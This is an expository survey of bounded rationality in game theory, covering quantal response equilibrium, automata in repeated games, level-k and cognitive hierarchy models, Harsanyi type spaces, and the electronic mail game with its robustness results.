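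Lehtinen and Kuorikoski argue in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory* that how much a false assumption matters depends on the conclusion drawn from it. They want critics to show that a particular result depends on the assumption. In the guessing game, replacing a fifth of the perfect reasoners with careless players changes the best guess from 0 to about 14, but in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff however the other player reasons.

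### Rationality as a limit on the modeller

Rubinstein also raises the possibility that rationality is "the minimal discipline to be imposed on the modeler" rather than a claim about people. Without that discipline, economists could choose among endless plausible models, and their conclusions would seem arbitrary. He calls the idea intriguing but does not try to settle whether it is right.

The average guess of about 37 in Nagel's experiments illustrates the problem, because many different models fit it. One modeller could assume that 48% of the players write 50 without thinking and the rest respond perfectly. Another could assume that everyone expects an average of about 55 and writes two thirds of it.

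But assuming rationality doesn't restrict economists as much as this suggests, because they can still choose the payoffs. For example, they explain the ultimatum game by assuming that players dislike inequality. Güth and Kliemt argue that economists adapt their models to each new subject with ad hoc assumptions, and so share a language but not a general theory.

There may also be other ways to narrow the choice. Weibull hopes that evolutionary models will eventually show which kinds of limited reasoning can survive in competition with others. Rubinstein later answered the charge that models of bounded rationality are arbitrary by pointing out that every model needs strong assumptions to reach conclusions. He asks that such models spell out a way of reasoning that is sensible and has some connection with real life. He considers a model bad if it merely has people violate rationality, without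 explaining how they think.

### Simon's exchange with Rubinstein

Simon thought that evidence should constrain models of bounded rationality. In December 1996 he wrote to Rubinstein about a draft of Rubinstein's book, complaining that it relied on casual observation, apart from some experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Simon wrote that his own idea of bounded rationality had come from watching how the city government of Milwaukee drew up its budgets. Rubinstein printed a reply to the letter.

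Simon also thought Rubinstein had ignored decades of work in psychology and artificial intelligence. Researchers had already used evidence about how people think to write computer programs that reproduced human problem-solving in detail. Simon wrote, "At the moment we don't need more models". Economists first needed evidence to decide which models were worth building. He wanted a small number of mechanisms that could explain most of what happens in the economy.

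Rubinstein replied that economic models can serve four purposes: to predict behaviour, to advise people, to sharpen economists' intuitions, or to find connections between the concepts people use when they think about economic life. He thought Simon had the first two in mind, while he was pursuing the fourth himself. He had already argued for this view of game theory in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991).

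Rubinstein illustrated this with the economist Harold Hotelling's model of sellers on a street. Suppose two sellers offer the same goods on a street 100 metres long, and customers go to whichever is nearer. If one stands at 30 metres and the other at 60, the first gets everyone up to the 45-metre mark. By moving to 59 metres, she would get everyone up to 59.5. Each seller gains by moving closer to the other until both stand in the middle. Real sellers have other motives and may stand elsewhere, but Rubinstein thought it worth knowing exactly why the desire for customers leads them to move towards the centre.

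He defended models of limited reasoning in the same way. Satisficing interested him because it seemed a reasonable part of how people decide, whether or not studies show that it is common. He compared economists to philosophers, who usually analyse ideas such as fairness without experiments. He agreed with Simon that departures from rationality should have some basis in observation, but he thought it was enough to confirm a model's basic ingredients without simulating human thought in detail.

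Rubinstein's reply works for economists who share his aims. It is of little use to those who use equilibrium to forecast prices or the effects of a new law, because they need to know whether people will behave as the model assumes. He continued to find the question difficult, and in Rubinstein (2004) he describes a dilemma over whether economists should use experiments to judge their models or whether the models are simply exercises in logic.

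Simon answered in February 1997 with his own questions for the field. Rubinstein had asked how different ways of reasoning are related, and whether they could explain why economic institutions exist. Simon wanted to know which ways of reasoning people use, what economic consequences follow, and how the arrival of computers in business was changing them.

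## Models that build in the players' limits

Game theorists who model players with limited abilities disagree about whether to keep equilibrium. Quantal response equilibrium keeps it but lets players make mistakes, and models of players as simple machines keep it but give players little memory. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models drop it and describe players who respond sensibly to mistaken expectations about what others will do.

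### Equilibrium with mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody chooses an action that is even slightly worse than another. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) lets players choose worse actions too, but the more they would lose by choosing an action, the less often they choose it. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to psychologists who asked people to compare the brightness of two lights. People rarely make mistakes when one light is much brighter, but do little better than guessing when the two are almost the same. In a game, players compare expected payoffs instead of brightness.

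The usual formula is the logit rule. If Row has two actions, she plays Up with probability

e^(λU) / (e^(λU) + e^(λD))

where U and D are her expected payoffs from Up and Down, and e is about 2.718. The number λ is her precision. At λ = 0 she ignores payoffs and plays each action half the time. At λ = 1 she chooses an action worth 1 more than the other 73% of the time, and an action worth 3 more 95% of the time. As λ grows, she comes closer to always choosing the better one.

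In a quantal response equilibrium, every player follows a rule like this and has correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action, mistakes included. In the earlier game with Up and Down, let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. Row's average payoff is 4q from Up and 1 − q from Down, while Column's is 1 − p from Left and p from Right. At λ = 1, the logit rule gives two equations:

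p = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 5q))

q = 1 / (1 + e^(2p − 1))

Both hold when p is about 0.72 and q about 0.39. Up then earns Row 1.56 on average and Down earns her 0.61, and the logit rule turns that difference back into a probability of 0.72. Other values of λ give other equilibria.

| Precision λ | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
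| 10 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| No mistakes (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Row plays Up half the time if she chooses at random and also if she never makes a mistake, but more often in between.

Quantal response equilibrium also removes an odd feature of the Nash equilibrium, in which Row still plays Up half the time when her payoff from Up and Left rises from 4 to 9. With λ = 1, the same rise increases Row's probability of playing Up from 72% to 89% and reduces Column's probability of playing Left from 39% to 31%.

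Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that Row plays Up more often after the increase in her payoff under any reasonable rule for making mistakes. If she did not, Column would have no reason to play Left less often. Up would then be worth more to Row than before, so she would play it more often, which is a contradiction.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a quantal response equilibrium always exists, and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as mistakes disappear. In almost every game, the logit version singles out one Nash equilibrium, even if the game has several. In Rowena and Colin's game, each chooses C half the time at λ = 0, so C is worth 1 on average and D is worth 0.5. As λ rises, both choose C more often, which makes C more attractive, and they end up in the better equilibrium.

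### When small mistakes have large effects

Mistakes scatter people's choices around the Nash equilibrium and also change what the other players should do. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two firms each name a price between 60 and 160. Both sell at the lower price, but the firm that named it sells one unit and the other sells a fraction of a unit. Each firm does best by naming a price just below its rival's, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 60, whatever the fraction.

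If the fraction is 0.8, however, a firm loses little by naming the higher price. So if its rival sometimes names a high price by mistake, the firm gains by raising its own price, which gives the rival a reason to go higher too. With a precision estimated from an earlier experiment on a different game, the logit model predicts an average price of 128 when the fraction is 0.8 and 78 when it is 0.2. People averaged 121 and just under 70.

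Allowing for mistakes can even reverse a prediction of Nash equilibrium. Suppose everyone in a group gets 0.80 if at least one person volunteers for a task, and volunteering costs 0.20. In the Nash equilibrium where everyone volunteers with the same probability, each person in a larger group is so much less likely to volunteer that the task is more likely to go undone. The chance that nobody volunteers is 6% in a group of two and 22% in a group of twelve.

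In the logit model, people sometimes volunteer when they needn't. At the precision that Goeree and colleagues use, each person volunteers at least about 10% of the time, however large the group, so the chance that nobody volunteers in a group of 50 is below 1%. Larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer in the experiment they cite.

### What the mistakes stand for

Harsanyi studied what happens as the private considerations behind mixed strategies become negligible, while McKelvey and Palfrey let them stay large enough to affect behaviour. The same formula can therefore describe a person who miscalculates or one who calculates perfectly but has unusual tastes, so a "mistake" in these models need not be a failure of reasoning.

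It can also describe curiosity. Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou (2018), in *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test*, apply the logit rule to the El Farol problem, where it seems odd to suppose that people misjudge the value of an evening at home. Their players know what staying home is worth, but also want to keep informed about the bar. Each player maximizes the expected payoff plus a bonus for dividing visits more evenly between going and staying home. If the bonus is a weight times the entropy of the player's choices, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, the result is exactly the logit rule, and λ is 1 divided by the weight. (In their experiments with groups of ten, a test rejected the version in which everyone behaves alike in half to three quarters of the sessions.)

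On any of these readings, quantal response equilibrium answers only part of the critics' objection. It doesn't require players to be perfectly rational, but it still requires them to know how often the others will choose each action. It is hard to see how a player who can't count on others to be rational would know these frequencies exactly.

### How much the mistakes can explain

In the general model of quantal response equilibrium, a random error that averages zero changes how much each action seems to be worth, and the player chooses whichever seems best. The logit rule follows if the errors are also independent of each other and share a distribution with a particular shape. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that if an analyst drops either independence or the common distribution, some pattern of errors will fit any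 behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen.

Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2, but a player chooses the worse one 90% of the time. An analyst can explain this by assuming that the player always judges the better action correctly, but overrates the worse one by 2 in 90% of cases and underrates it by 18 in the other 10%. These errors average zero. Whenever the player overrates the worse action, it seems to be worth 3, so the player chooses it.

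Goeree and colleagues replied to an early draft of this criticism in their 2005 paper by restricting how players respond to payoffs instead of restricting the errors. They require four things:

- Every action has some chance of being chosen.
- Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
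- The player chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

These conditions rule out 85% of the possible combinations in the game with Up and Down. Suppose Row played Up less than half the time. Left would then be better for Column, who would play it more than half the time. But Up is better for Row whenever Column plays Left more than 20% of the time, so Row would play Up more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Row must therefore play Up more than half the time, and Column must play Left between 20% and 50% of the time. If both players also follow the logit rule with the same λ, the remaining combinations lie on a single curve.

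Other games test the model much less strictly. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that it can explain any rate of cooperation below 50% in a prisoner's dilemma. Using one value of λ for several games, as in the pricing experiment, makes the test stricter, but Haile and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate a new value for each game.

The estimates can be unstable even within one experiment. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, fitted the logit model to an experiment in which people repeatedly played the game with Up and Down. The best-fitting precision, in units based on money, was 1.8 for the first 16 rounds, 1.6 for the next 16 and 3.3 for the 16 after that. For the last four rounds, one estimation method gave a precision so high that it amounted to Nash equilibrium, while another gave 0, which is equivalent to tossing a coin. Row players chose Up only 45.5%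 of the time in those rounds, but the model predicts at least 50% at any precision.

Haile and colleagues also question the assumption of independent errors, since people may misjudge similar actions in similar ways. Suppose Up and Down are equally good, so Row plays each half the time under the logit rule. If an analyst lists Up twice, once for each hand Row might use to press the button, she plays Up two thirds of the time under the same rule, even though only the description of her situation has changed.

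One remedy is to add other motives to the model. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) adds a dislike of risk. This gives the analyst another parameter to adjust, but its estimated values were similar in different games and close to estimates from auctions and lotteries. That agreement makes the assumption less arbitrary than one made to fit a single result.

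Another approach is to avoid assuming a specific formula for players' errors. Goeree, Holt and colleagues, in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, propose a model that predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single point. Even without a formula, the general theory can fail a test, provided that the test covers several games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) used a series of related games and rejected quantal response equilibrium for the subjects taken together. For more than half of the subjects individually, however, it did not reject the hypothesis that they responded to payoffs as the theory assumes.

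### Players as simple machines

In 1985 the mathematician Abraham Neyman modeled players with limited memory instead of limited accuracy. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a simple machine that plays a repeated game for them. The machine has a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the opponent's action determine its next state. The machine keeps no other record of the past, so the number of states limits how much it can remember.

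In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A machine needs only two states to play this strategy, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects, and it starts in the cooperating state.

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
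| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

Suppose two players play the earlier prisoner's dilemma 100 times, and both use this machine. They cooperate throughout and earn 3 a round, for a total of 300. A player who defected only in the last round would earn 301, since the opponent would have no chance to retaliate. If the players have no limits, this temptation ends cooperation in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

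A small machine can't wait until the last round to defect. Because its opponent cooperates every time, the machine can tell one round from another only by moving to a new state in each. To cooperate 99 times and then defect, it needs 100 states. With fewer states it can only defect earlier, which lowers its total payoff. A machine that defects in the last two rounds, for example, gets 4 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3. So if each player's machine must have between 2 and 99 states, tit-for-tat on both sides is a Nash equilibrium, and the players cooperate in all 100 rounds.

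Neyman also found equilibria close to full cooperation for machines with many more states than there are rounds. In these equilibria, the players have to follow a complicated pattern of play, which uses up the states they would need to count the rounds.

Ariel Rubinstein (1986) and then Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) studied infinitely repeated games. They set no limit on the number of states, but assumed that players prefer a smaller machine if it earns as much. This preference undermines tit-for-tat. When two tit-for-tat machines meet, neither ever enters the state that punishes defection, so a player can use one fewer state by switching to a machine that always cooperates. The other player can then defect every time without being punished.

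Cooperation can survive if the players use the state that punishes defection. Suppose both machines defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, but go back to the start if the opponent departs from this pattern. Each machine then uses both of its states. Against such an opponent, a machine that always cooperated would earn nothing, because the opponent would stay in its first state and keep defecting. A machine that always defected would alternate between earning 1 and 4, an average of 2.5, less than the 3 that each player gets by cooperating.

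Abreu and Rubinstein showed that even a slight preference for smaller machines rules out most patterns of play. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players must either choose the same action in every round or choose opposite actions in every round. Without this preference, patient players can sustain almost any pattern that gives both of them more than constant defection would.

Although these models are meant to represent bounded rationality, they limit only the machines. The players compare all the available machines without effort and choose the best. In 1990 Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that finding the best machine can be a very hard computation for a player who is unsure which of several machines she will face. A player might need far more ability to choose a simple strategy than to carry out a complicated one.

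Rubinstein distinguishes models of this kind from evolutionary ones, in which people respond automatically without deliberating. His wider objection to existing ideas of equilibrium is that they assume people already know which equilibrium they are in. He wants models in which people have to work out what is going on around them. Level-k models are an attempt to describe how people might do this, at least the first time they play.

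### A few steps of reasoning

In a level-k model, each player best-responds on the assumption that the others reason one step less. In the two-thirds guessing game, level-0 players write down a number at random, so they average 50. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and writes two thirds of that, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to write 33.3 and so writes 22.2, and a level-3 player writes 14.8.

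Everyone above level 0 is rational, but their beliefs are usually wrong. A level-3 player, for example, thinks that everyone else is at level 2. The regress of beliefs therefore ends after a few steps, whereas equilibrium requires every player's beliefs to be correct.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, made these beliefs less extreme. Their players also think that nobody else reasons as far as they do, but they know what proportion of the others is at each level. Camerer and colleagues assume that each extra step is harder to take because people have limited working memory. If the ratio of people at level k to people at level k−1 is proportional to 1/k, the levels follow a Poisson distribution. Its only parameter is the average number of steps, and they suggest 1.5 for many games.

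If the average level is 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player considers only these two groups, which are in the ratio 40 to 60. She therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and writes two thirds of that, or 26.7. This is higher than the 22.2 she would write if she thought everyone else was at level 1, because she allows for the people who write numbers at random.

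| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The two models differ more as the level rises. Level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, but cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3, which is two thirds of the average guess in the model. Higher-level players in the cognitive hierarchy model have more accurate beliefs because they leave out fewer of the other players. In the level-k model, a player who thinks ten steps ahead guesses less than 1 and almost certainly loses.

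The difference also affects how people would behave on their first visit to El Farol, before they had any attendance figures. Suppose level-0 people toss a coin, and everyone else goes if they expect fewer people than the limit. In the level-k model, level-1 people expect 50 and go. Level-2 people expect everyone to go and stay home, level-3 people expect an empty bar and go, and so on. With the shares in the table, about 59 people turn up, which happens to suit a limit of 60, but the same number would turn up if the limit were 90.

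In the cognitive hierarchy model, about 59 people go if the limit is 60 and about 89 if it is 90. With a limit of 60, level-2 people expect an attendance of 80, so they stay at home, while level-3 people expect 55, so they go. The choices of people at higher levels therefore bring the total close to the limit. With a limit of 90, everyone above level 0 goes. Camerer and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why total entry in similar experiments is close to the number of entrants the market can support, even when people play only once.

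Like the logit model, the cognitive hierarchy model can select among equilibria. In Rowena and Colin's game, a level-1 player expects the other to choose at random and so picks C. Players at all higher levels then pick C too.

Camerer and colleagues point out that their cognitive hierarchy model assumes players best respond but not that their beliefs are correct, while quantal response equilibrium does the reverse. A model can also drop both assumptions. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer let players differ in how precisely they respond to payoffs. In one version, everyone knows how precision varies among the players. In another, players underestimate how precise the others are, and cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this second version.

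### Where the steps begin

Both step-by-step models depend on an assumption about what level-0 players do. Camerer and colleagues call random choice a "placeholder assumption", and changing it changes every later step. In the guessing game, someone who writes 33.3 could be a level-1 player who expects others to average 50. She could also be a level-2 player who thinks that level-0 players average 75, so that level-1 players write 50. If an analyst may choose both the starting point and the number of steps, he can learn very little from a single guess about how she reasoned.

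Researchers can reduce this freedom by watching the same person play many different games. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford had people play 16 guessing games with different payoffs, chosen so that rival theories predicted clearly different guesses. They also recorded which payoffs people looked up. Most subjects understood the games and tried to earn as much as possible, but many had an oversimplified idea of what the others would do. This is evidence that the problem lay in their beliefs about others, as level-k models assume, and not in careless choices. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a 2012 survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, recommends these models mainly for people's first responses to a game.

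Random choice is a natural starting point when people choose a number from a range, but not when the options have labels that attract attention. Suppose one player hides a prize in one of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A, and another player chooses one box to search. In equilibrium, each player chooses each box a quarter of the time. If level-0 players chose at random, a level-1 player would have no reason to prefer any box, and the model could not explain why people choose some boxes more often than others. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri therefore assumed in 2007 that level-0 players favour the boxes that stand out, and their model fitted the results of such games.

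Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which options people find most noticeable. When he used any of these measurements for level 0, the level-k model no longer explained how people play hide-and-seek games. It fitted well after he changed it so that players choose the more noticeable option when options have equal payoffs. But neither version explained behaviour in another game, in which both players try to choose different options.

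## Whether the regress of beliefs can be closed

Morgenstern thought that Holmes could never finish working out what Moriarty thinks that Holmes thinks, and Arthur called problems of this kind ill-defined. Many game theorists reply that nobody has to go through the chain of beliefs one step at a time, because a short table can describe the whole chain. They are right, but the table doesn't determine where Holmes should get off the train. Rational players' choices can also depend on beliefs too far along the chain for anyone to have in mind.

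### Harsanyi's types

John Harsanyi introduced the method in 1967–68. He gave each player a set of possible types. Each type has a belief about the other players' types, and those types have beliefs about types too, so a type specifies beliefs about beliefs at every level. Harsanyi used types mainly for players who are unsure of each other's payoffs, but they work equally well for players who are unsure of each other's actions. Aumann and Brandenburger stated their theorems in terms of types.

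Suppose there are two types of Holmes and two of Moriarty, with the same payoffs as before.

| Type | Gets off at | Belief about the other man |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes 1 | Canterbury | Certain that he faces Moriarty 1 |
| Holmes 2 | Dover | 30% Moriarty 1, 70% Moriarty 2 |
| Moriarty 1 | Dover | 50% Holmes 1, 50% Holmes 2 |
| Moriarty 2 | Canterbury | Certain that he faces Holmes 1 |

The first three levels of Holmes 1's beliefs are:

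1. He is certain that Moriarty will go to Dover.
2. He is certain that Moriarty thinks Holmes is equally likely to get off at either station.
3. He is certain that Moriarty sees two equally likely possibilities: that Holmes is sure Moriarty will go to Dover, and that Holmes thinks this only 30% likely.

The later levels follow in the same way. Each type also makes a best response. Moriarty 1, for example, expects 50 from Dover and 25 from Canterbury. So each man is rational, is certain that the other is rational, is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end. Four lines are enough to describe this whole infinite chain.

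The regress is therefore not a contradiction. But a type only specifies which belief a player holds, and doesn't explain why he holds it rather than another, which is what Sugden asked. Holmes 1 is certain that he isn't facing Moriarty 2, who would kill him at Canterbury, but nothing in the table supports his certainty.

### Whether every chain has a type

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, showed that a suitable set of types can represent all of Harsanyi's infinite chains, so an economist who uses types need not rule out any beliefs unknowingly. They also showed that a model with finitely many states can approximate any such game.

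The chains do have to be coherent, which means that beliefs at different levels must agree. *Epistemic game theory* explains that a second-level belief has to cover both what the other player will do and what that player expects. Holmes needs to consider these together to judge whether Moriarty is acting rationally. Holmes's second-level belief therefore includes a probability that Moriarty will go to Dover, and this must equal the probability in his first-level belief.

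In 1993 Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a simpler proof in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*. They showed that a coherent chain is equivalent to a single probability distribution over everything Holmes is unsure about, including Moriarty's entire chain. His beliefs at the finite levels therefore determine all the rest. They also showed that if it is common knowledge that everyone's beliefs are coherent, the set of all such chains is a set of types. Game theorists call this set the universal type space, and it contains every smaller model of the kind in the table. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, proved that a universal type space exists without the assumptions about closeness and continuity that Mertens and Zamir had needed.

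These results also help with a problem that Dekel and Gul raise. Saying that rationality is common knowledge makes little sense unless the players also know the model in which the theorist defines common knowledge. Harsanyi's construction provides a model that we can take them all to know, since each state fully describes everyone's beliefs. But it does not provide a common prior, so economists who want one still have to assume it.

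### A belief that Ann cannot hold

The universal type space contains every coherent chain of probabilities, but some beliefs that people can put into words are impossible. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) gives an example that relies on distinguishing what a person believes from what they assume. A person's assumption is their strongest belief, the one that implies all their other beliefs. The impossible case is "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

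Whether or not Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, a contradiction follows. If she does, what she thinks Bob assumes is true, so she should not believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't, what she thinks Bob assumes is false, so she should believe that it is wrong.

A simpler argument shows why it is hard to include every possible assumption in a model. Suppose Bob has three possible states of mind. Ann could assume he is in a particular one, in one of a particular two, or in any of the three. That gives seven possible assumptions, so she needs seven states of mind to cover them. But Bob then needs 127 to cover every assumption about Ann, and Ann needs far more to cover every assumption about Bob. They can never both have enough states, even if each has infinitely many.

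Brandenburger and Keisler proved the stronger result that every model leaves out some assumption one player could state about the other, even if players can form beliefs only about what they can express in first-order logic. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some".

Small restrictions remove the paradox. Brandenburger and Keisler built models in which players can believe, though not necessarily assume, anything that is possible, and others in which both players can assume anything possible that they can express without "not". Universal type spaces avoid the paradox because they restrict the events to which players can assign probabilities. The paradox therefore doesn't make ordinary beliefs about other people's beliefs incoherent, but it limits theorists who want a model containing every possible belief. Some arguments for backward induction require such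 a model.

The chain is also easier to close with probabilities than in models of knowledge. For the latter, *The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge* (1999) finds that a first level, a second level and so on may not be enough to describe what the players know. Whether they are enough may depend on how much detail the underlying states include.

### The electronic mail game

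Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that players can't always treat a very long chain of shared knowledge as common knowledge and ignore its distant levels. The numbers below come from the version of the game in Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, multiplied by five to avoid fractions.

Two generals each decide whether to attack an enemy. A general who stays in camp gets 0.

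| Enemy | Payoff to each if both attack | Payoff for attacking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | −2 | −7 |
| Weak | 2 | −3 |

If it is common knowledge that the enemy is weak, there is an equilibrium in which both generals attack and another in which both stay in camp. Now suppose that the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that only the first general finds out which. If the enemy is weak, the first general's computer emails the second general's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives. Every message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

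Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge. After the first, the second general knows that the enemy is weak. After her confirmation arrives, the first general knows that she knows. After his reply arrives, she knows that he knows that she knows. But neither of them ever attacks:

- If the first general sees that the enemy is strong, he stays in camp, because attacking would give him a negative payoff whatever the second general did.
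- If the second general hears nothing, either the enemy is strong (probability 1/2) or the enemy is weak and the email got lost (1/4). A strong enemy is twice as likely, so attacking would earn her at most 2/3 × (−7) + 1/3 × 2 = −4. She stays in camp.
- If the first general sends an email and hears nothing back, it is twice as likely that his email got lost as that her confirmation did. There is therefore a 2/3 chance that she heard nothing and is staying in camp. Attacking would earn him at most 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 2 = −4/3, so he stays too.
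- If the second general receives one email and hears nothing after confirming it, there is a 2/3 chance that her confirmation got lost. In that case the first general is staying in camp, so she does the same.

The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive. After twenty, the generals share about twenty levels of knowledge that the enemy is weak, and they still stay in camp. More reliable email wouldn't help. Even if only one message in a hundred got lost, a general who stopped hearing from the other would think it slightly more likely that his own last message was lost than that the reply was, because a reply is sent only if his message arrives. Attacking would then earn him at most about −0.5. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

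Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real generals would behave this way after a long exchange. He suggested that people would act differently because they don't reason by mathematical induction. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) cites an experiment by Colin Camerer in which people did coordinate after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until they could no longer coordinate.

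### When distant beliefs decide the outcome

Weinstein and Yildiz also reverse the result by replacing the strong enemy with a helpless one, against whom each general earns 6 if both attack and 1 for attacking alone. If the first general sees that the enemy is helpless, he attacks. If the second general hears nothing, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the enemy is helpless, so attacking earns her at least 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−3) = 3. If the first general knows that the enemy is weak and hears nothing back, there is a 2/3 chance that the second general heard nothing and will attack, so attacking earns him at least 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−3) = 1/3. The argument continues as before, but now leads to everyone attacking.

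In both versions, a general who has exchanged twenty messages knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other general knows this, and so on for about twenty levels. He attacks in one version and stays in camp in the other. The only difference is whether the chain of beliefs eventually reaches a case where the enemy is strong or one where the enemy is helpless.

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that the same thing can happen in almost any game. They assume that, for each action, some possible payoffs would make it the best choice whatever the others did. If an action is rationalizable for a player in a finite model, the player's beliefs can stay almost the same for as many levels as an analyst checks, yet differ beyond that point in a way that makes this action the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes in beliefs.

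In Bernheim's game, the only equilibrium is Middle and Centre. Suppose Row knows the payoffs, knows that Column knows them, and so on for nearly a hundred levels, until the chain reaches an imagined Column with different payoffs, for whom Left is always best. A Row who expects Left plays Bottom, a Column who expects Bottom plays Right, a Row who expects Right plays Top, and a Column who expects Top plays Left, which restarts the cycle. If the real Row is 99 steps from the end, she must play Top. She would have to play Bottom if Right were always best for the imagined Column, and Middle if Centre were. So an economist who predicts Middle is relying on an assumption about what Row believes almost a hundred levels up.

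Economists often use equilibrium, or a stricter condition, to choose among rationalizable outcomes. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that if no facts about payoffs are common knowledge, the only robust predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable outcome. This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the only rationalizable action. But the prediction that the generals will attack is not robust, and neither is the prediction that they won't. Weinstein and Yildiz found a similar problem in repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*. For any achievable payoffs that give all players at least what they could secure for themselves, some slight change in the players' beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones.

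The theorem also gives defenders of equilibrium some support against Arthur. In a precise mathematical sense, nearly every complete chain of beliefs leaves each player with only one rationalizable action, though Weinstein and Yildiz warn that other definitions of "nearly every" might give a different result. So a problem that seems ill-defined usually has a definite answer once the whole chain is specified. But nobody can observe the whole chain, and Weinstein and Yildiz think players themselves have only partly worked out their beliefs.

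### Which predictions survive

Defenders can use these results to find out what a prediction depends on. In the generals' game, attacking alone is always worth 5 less than attacking together. Suppose the value of a joint attack can be any number, and each general privately sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that, under mild conditions, each general attacks if the estimate is above 2.5 and stays in camp if it is below. When the enemy is weak, a joint attack is worth 2, so both generals would almost certainly stay in camp.

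Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later showed that public information can change this. If the generals also see a public report, a good enough report makes them attack a weak enemy and a bad enough one makes them stay in camp, even when their private estimates are much more accurate than the report. An economist who knows what public information the generals have can therefore make a prediction.

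Another response is to be stricter about which situations count as similar. Atsushi Kajii and Morris require a similar model to give the game in question a high probability from the start. The email stories fail this test because the enemy has only a 50% chance of being weak. According to Weinstein and Yildiz, some models that pass the test make the generals stay in camp, but none makes them attack. The standard is useful where there really was an earlier stage with known probabilities, but it is demanding even then. Dekel and Gul report that the only standard solution to pass the test is a correlated equilibrium that is unique in its game.

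Penta (2013) argues that Weinstein and Yildiz's test is too demanding in many settings, because it treats almost nothing about payoffs as common knowledge. If it were common knowledge that the enemy could not be helpless, no beliefs would make attacking the only rational choice, because a general who expected the other to stay in camp would do better to stay too. Penta studies which predictions survive when some facts about payoffs remain common knowledge. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, does something similar for games in which players learn and act over time.

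### Chains that stop

If real people think only a few levels ahead, a model can stop there too. Kets (2021), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, changes Harsanyi's types to allow this. Suppose Ann thinks about what Bob will do and what he expects her to do, but goes no further. If two types of Bob differ only in what they think Ann expects, she has beliefs about the pair but no opinion about which of the two she faces. Kets proves that such types can represent chains of beliefs of any length, finite or infinite. Unlike in level-k models, Ann doesn't have to think that Bob reasons less deeply than she does. But no single type space contains all the others any longer.

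Limits on reasoning can also make predictions more robust. In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, Heifetz and Kets (2018) drop the assumption that every player can reason without limit. They find that, for a class of models, every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching strategies) then survives small changes in beliefs far along the regress.

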